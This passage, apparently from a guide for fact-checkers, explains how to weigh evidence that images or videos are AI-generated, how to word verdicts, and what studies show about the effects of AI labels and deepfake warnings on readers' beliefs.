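|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 24% |
| No watermark | 0.68 | 18% |
| "Real" result from the detector | 0.41 | 8% |
| Independent second angle | 0.05 (assumed) | 0.4% |

The second angle lowers the chance more than the other two checks combined. On its own, it would have lowered it from 24% to 1.6%. A fact-checker with an hour left would therefore do better looking for another witness than trying more software.

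The 0.4% is only the chance that AI was involved. Both recordings could be genuine but three years old, in which case the caption would still be false.

### When two checks share the same weakness

Multiplying ratios gives the wrong answer if the checks tend to fail on the same footage. Suppose the fact-checker runs a second detector that is as accurate as the first, and it also labels the footage real. If the two detectors made mistakes independently, this would lower the chance that the footage is AI-generated from 8% to 3.4%. If the second detector misses 80% of the fakes that the first one missed, the chance falls only to 6.6%. If it misses all of them and accepts the same real photos as the first, the chance stays at 8%.

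Detectors tended to miss the same fakes in the benchmark. Gemini caught 60% of the AI images overall but only 48% of those that all ten visual detectors missed.

The 8% in the table is probably too low for a related reason. Gemini's recall in the benchmark probably depended partly on visible watermarks, and the fact-checker has already found none in this frame. If Gemini's recall fell here by 12.8 percentage points, the average drop for general-purpose models on cropped images, its "real" result would lower the chance that the frame is AI-generated to about 10%. The second angle would then lower that chance to 0.6% instead of 0.4%, so the error makes little difference once there is strong evidence of a different kind.

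Evidence that footage is fake can overlap too. If an expert and a fact-checker both point to the same extra finger, their observations count as one piece of evidence, and poor image quality could have misled them both.

### How much proof a verdict needs

Fact-checkers generally need stronger proof to call a video fake if it was posted by a government's official account than if it was posted by an anonymous one, because officials who publish a generated speech could be exposed by anyone who knows where the speaker was that day.

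Suppose 1% of official videos and 24% of anonymous clips involve AI, and a particular oddity is five times as likely in an AI video as in a genuine one (a likelihood ratio of five). The 1% and the ratio of five are invented. Finding that oddity would raise the chance of AI to 61% for the anonymous clip but only to about 5% for the official video. To reach 95%, the anonymous clip would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 60, and the official video about 1,900.

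EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* describes an official White House video in which President Trump's little finger vanished for a split second. Many viewers decided that AI had made or altered the video, which the White House denied. The finger vanished at what seemed to be a cut, so ordinary editing could explain it. The denial is weak evidence that the video is real, but the missing finger is far from enough to show that the White House generated the speech with AI.

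Official accounts deserve more benefit of the doubt about some kinds of falsehood than others. Poynter reports that the White House published an altered photo of an arrested protester, which millions of people saw on X. Editing a photo is easier to get away with than inventing a speech, and an account that has published one altered photo is more likely to publish another. An authentic official video can also contain false statements.

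How much proof a fact-checker needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. As a simple rule, they could call footage fake only when the expected benefit of being right is greater than the expected harm of being wrong.

minimum chance that it is fake = harm if wrong ÷ (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

If wrongly rejecting a genuine video of a killing would do 19 times as much harm as exposing a fake one would do good, a fact-checker needs to be at least 95% sure the video is fake before saying so. For a joke picture, where the harm and benefit might be about equal, 50% would be enough. Nobody can measure these harms and benefits precisely, and most fact-checkers would rightly want to be more than 50% sure before publishing anything. But the rule still shows why one threshold doesn't suit every case.

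### Whether to publish uncertainty

Journalists at the June 2026 Princeton workshop complained that detectors' confidence scores are little use in reporting. According to Schellmann and Kshirsagar, they said a 70% rating that an image isn't AI-generated doesn't help them, because they and their audiences want to know whether the image is authentic. Reporters also often can't explain how a tool arrived at its score.

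Newsrooms are right not to publish a score they can't explain, but labeling an image "authentic" because it scored 70% would hide the uncertainty. Even if the score were a reliable probability, a newsroom that called every such image authentic would be wrong 30 times in 100. A score like that is a reason to keep checking. If further checks produce no better evidence, the newsroom should say it doesn't know whether the image is authentic.

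News organisations can publish an image they can't fully verify if they tell readers so. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, President Trump posted a photo that supposedly showed Maduro handcuffed aboard a US warship. Trusting News' *In AI age, explain how you verify visuals* describes how Meaghan Looram, the New York Times's director of photography, acknowledged that the newspaper couldn't fully verify the photo but considered it newsworthy enough to publish with that warning.

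The photo was news partly because the president had posted it, whether or not it was authentic. That reasoning doesn't apply to an unverified clip from an unknown account, since publishing it would mainly give it a larger audience.

A verdict can give a definite answer to the main claim even when other questions remain open. A fact-checker can say that the new tax announced in a recording doesn't exist, and that experts couldn't determine whether the voice was AI-generated. Readers then get a clear answer about the tax, and the fact-checker won't have to retract anything if an impersonator later admits to making the recording.

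### Choosing the words

Common verdicts differ in how much evidence they require and in how readers can misunderstand them.

| Wording | Evidence needed | How readers may misunderstand it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | A reliable watermark, an admission or equally strong proof that AI made the whole scene | They may assume that the event never happened |
| "Almost certainly AI-generated" | Several independent signs, with no credible innocent explanation | They may not notice that some doubt remains |
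| "Fake" | Proof that the footage isn't what the post says it is | They can't tell if it was generated, edited or staged |
| "We found no sign of AI" | Checks that could have found signs but didn't | They may take it as proof that the footage is genuine |
| "This claim is false" | Evidence about the claim itself | They may assume that the picture is fake too |
| "Unverified" | A real attempt that settled nothing | They may take it as a polite way of saying "false" |

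Full Fact's headlines, some of which Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues list, show the difference between answering a claim and describing a video. "No, a £15 'clean water levy' isn't being rolled out across the UK" answers the question most readers have, without explaining how the video was made. A headline about "another AI-generated video" of Donald Trump criticising Keir Starmer describes the video, so readers have to infer that Trump didn't make the remarks. The headline about the satellite picture called the picture fake and the claims about it false.

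In an article on the Kerch Bridge, Payne asks whether "a real video" shows the damage and answers that this claim is not true. A hurried reader could conclude that the bridge was undamaged. Adding a sentence that says the check didn't establish the real bridge's condition would prevent this.

If footage is AI-edited, the verdict should name the part that changed, such as an object added to someone's hand, because the rest of the scene may still be good evidence.

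### What AI labels do to belief

Readers often treat a label about how a picture was made as a judgement about whether the claim is true. *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026) describes a study that tested this, by Sandra Höltervennhoff of CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre. The 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the European Union, judged claims in social media posts. Some posts had AI-generated images and others had real ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims for each type of image.

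When a false claim came with an AI image, labels slightly raised the share of correct answers, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photos. The last effect is worrying because miscaptioned footage is probably still more common than AI fakes. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

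The researchers couldn't find enough real examples of true claims with AI images, so they created some by rewriting the captions of false posts to make the claims true. The finding may therefore not apply fully to ordinary illustrated news, but a larger study supports it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels reduced belief in political news posts and willingness to share them even when the claims were true.

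The Debrief reports on another experiment, with more than 400 participants, in which an AI label on science posts made false information more credible and correct information less credible. Since the other studies found that labels reduce belief in false posts, this result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. The effect may also depend on the subject or on what people expect of AI.

People can accept that AI made something and still let it influence them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by nearly ten percentage points on average. Of those told who had written the message, 92% believed the label, but labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds. *From AI labels to trust* found that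 labels made AI-generated video clips seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or on whether people intended to share them.

Labels could also discourage creators from disclosing that they used AI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which labelled posts received less engagement.

### Whether unlabelled posts gain trust

If some AI images carry labels, people may assume the unlabeled ones are real. In *Implied Authenticity Effect* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with AI-generated or AI-altered images and half with news photographs. Some participants saw labels on three of the six AI images, while others saw no labels. Everyone rated whether the event in each image really happened.

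Labels lowered the ratings of AI images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. "AI-generated" and "Misleading" worked equally well, but both labels came with a sentence mentioning AI, so the test didn't fully separate the effects of the two wordings. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 0.019 higher, about a fifth the size of the direct effect.

The increase may be harmless if it mostly makes people trust real photos. It was 0.024 for the news photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the second figure was too small to distinguish from chance. But the experiment was too small to show a real difference between the two.

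As a rough estimate from these results, a platform needs to label more than about 17% of fakes to reduce overall belief in them. This assumes that each label lowers belief in one fake by 0.091 and that the presence of labels raises belief in every unlabelled fake by 0.019.

0.17 × 0.091 ≈ 0.83 × 0.019

With the smaller figure of 0.011, the break-even point would be about 11%. Both estimates assume that a few labels raise trust in unlabelled images as much as many labels do. In the experiment, labels covered half the AI images, so sparser labels probably have a weaker effect. Both estimates also ignore true claims that lose credibility because they have a labelled picture.

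### Why corrections don't fully work

People can still rely on a video they know is fake, even after a clear warning. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made videos of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe and a fictional vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. Each confession had a deepfake version and a real version in which an actor read the same script. Some participants first saw a warning that the video had been identified as a deepfake.

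| Share who believed the confession because of the video | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, warning | Real video, no warning | Real video, false warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 2023 | 86% | 47% | 90% | 66% |
| Influencer, 2024 | 88% | 56% | 83% | 79% |

The warning greatly reduced the deepfakes' influence, but about half the participants still relied on them. Among people who said they believed the video was fake, 45% to 54% still used it to conclude that the person was guilty, depending on the experiment. The scenario was fictional, and some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story, so the effect could be smaller for real people in the news.

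The effects of false warnings are a reason to require strong proof before calling a video fake. In the official's case, wrongly calling the real video a deepfake reduced the share of people who relied on it from 90% to 66%. A fact-checker who makes that mistake can weaken genuine evidence much as a politician's false denial would. Clark and Lewandowsky also advise against general warnings that deepfakes exist. In their test, such a warning made people less convinced by the real confession without making them more likely to think it was fake.

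A cautiously worded warning can reduce a deepfake's influence without eliminating it. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then saw a deepfake witness accuse a politician of being the driver. Some were warned that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". They thought the politician less likely to be guilty than participants who saw the video without a warning, but more likely than those who never saw the video.

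Spearing and colleagues suggest that rejecting the accusation left participants without a known driver for the crash, so they kept using the only explanation they had. If that is right, a correction should work better when it says what really happened. For an old clip with a new caption, the fact-checker can usually supply the true date and place. A fully generated scene has no true version, although a fact-checker can sometimes show who made it and why.

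Who issues a correction seems to matter less than one might expect. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, compared AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes among 1,018 Dutch participants and found no significant difference overall. On immigration, community notes worked best, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views, possibly because they trust other users more than they trust professional fact-checkers.

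### Whether showing the method helps

Trusting News recommends that newsrooms explain how they verified a picture, since anyone can write "verified" or "fact check" above one. It gives the example of a Reuters article about a false image of Renee Good just before an immigration officer killed her. Reuters compared the image with verified photos from the scene and pointed out differences in her position in the car, her expression and the background.

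It is still uncertain whether such explanations make corrections more convincing. Spearing and colleagues leave the effect of explaining how someone detected a fake to future research. Weikmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels that gave context worked better than simple tags. But Feng and colleagues found that detailed information about a file's origin sometimes made people doubt pictures that weren't deceptive.

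In the first deepfake experiment, 52 people who had seen a specific warning said the video was fake. When explaining why, 62% mentioned something they had noticed in the video, while 42% mentioned the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky take this as a sign that people didn't fully trust the warning. If so, readers may find a fake picture beside the real photograph more persuasive than a label, because they can see the difference for themselves. But they may also start looking for oddities in genuine videos, as people did with Netanyahu's hands.

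Publishing the method is useful even if it persuades nobody. Schellmann and colleagues urge specialist teams to describe their checks step by step so that newsrooms with fewer resources can learn from them. Readers can also find mistakes if they have the coordinates, the earlier copy and the name of the detector. The fact-checker should leave out anything that would identify a frightened witness, and say that they have done so.
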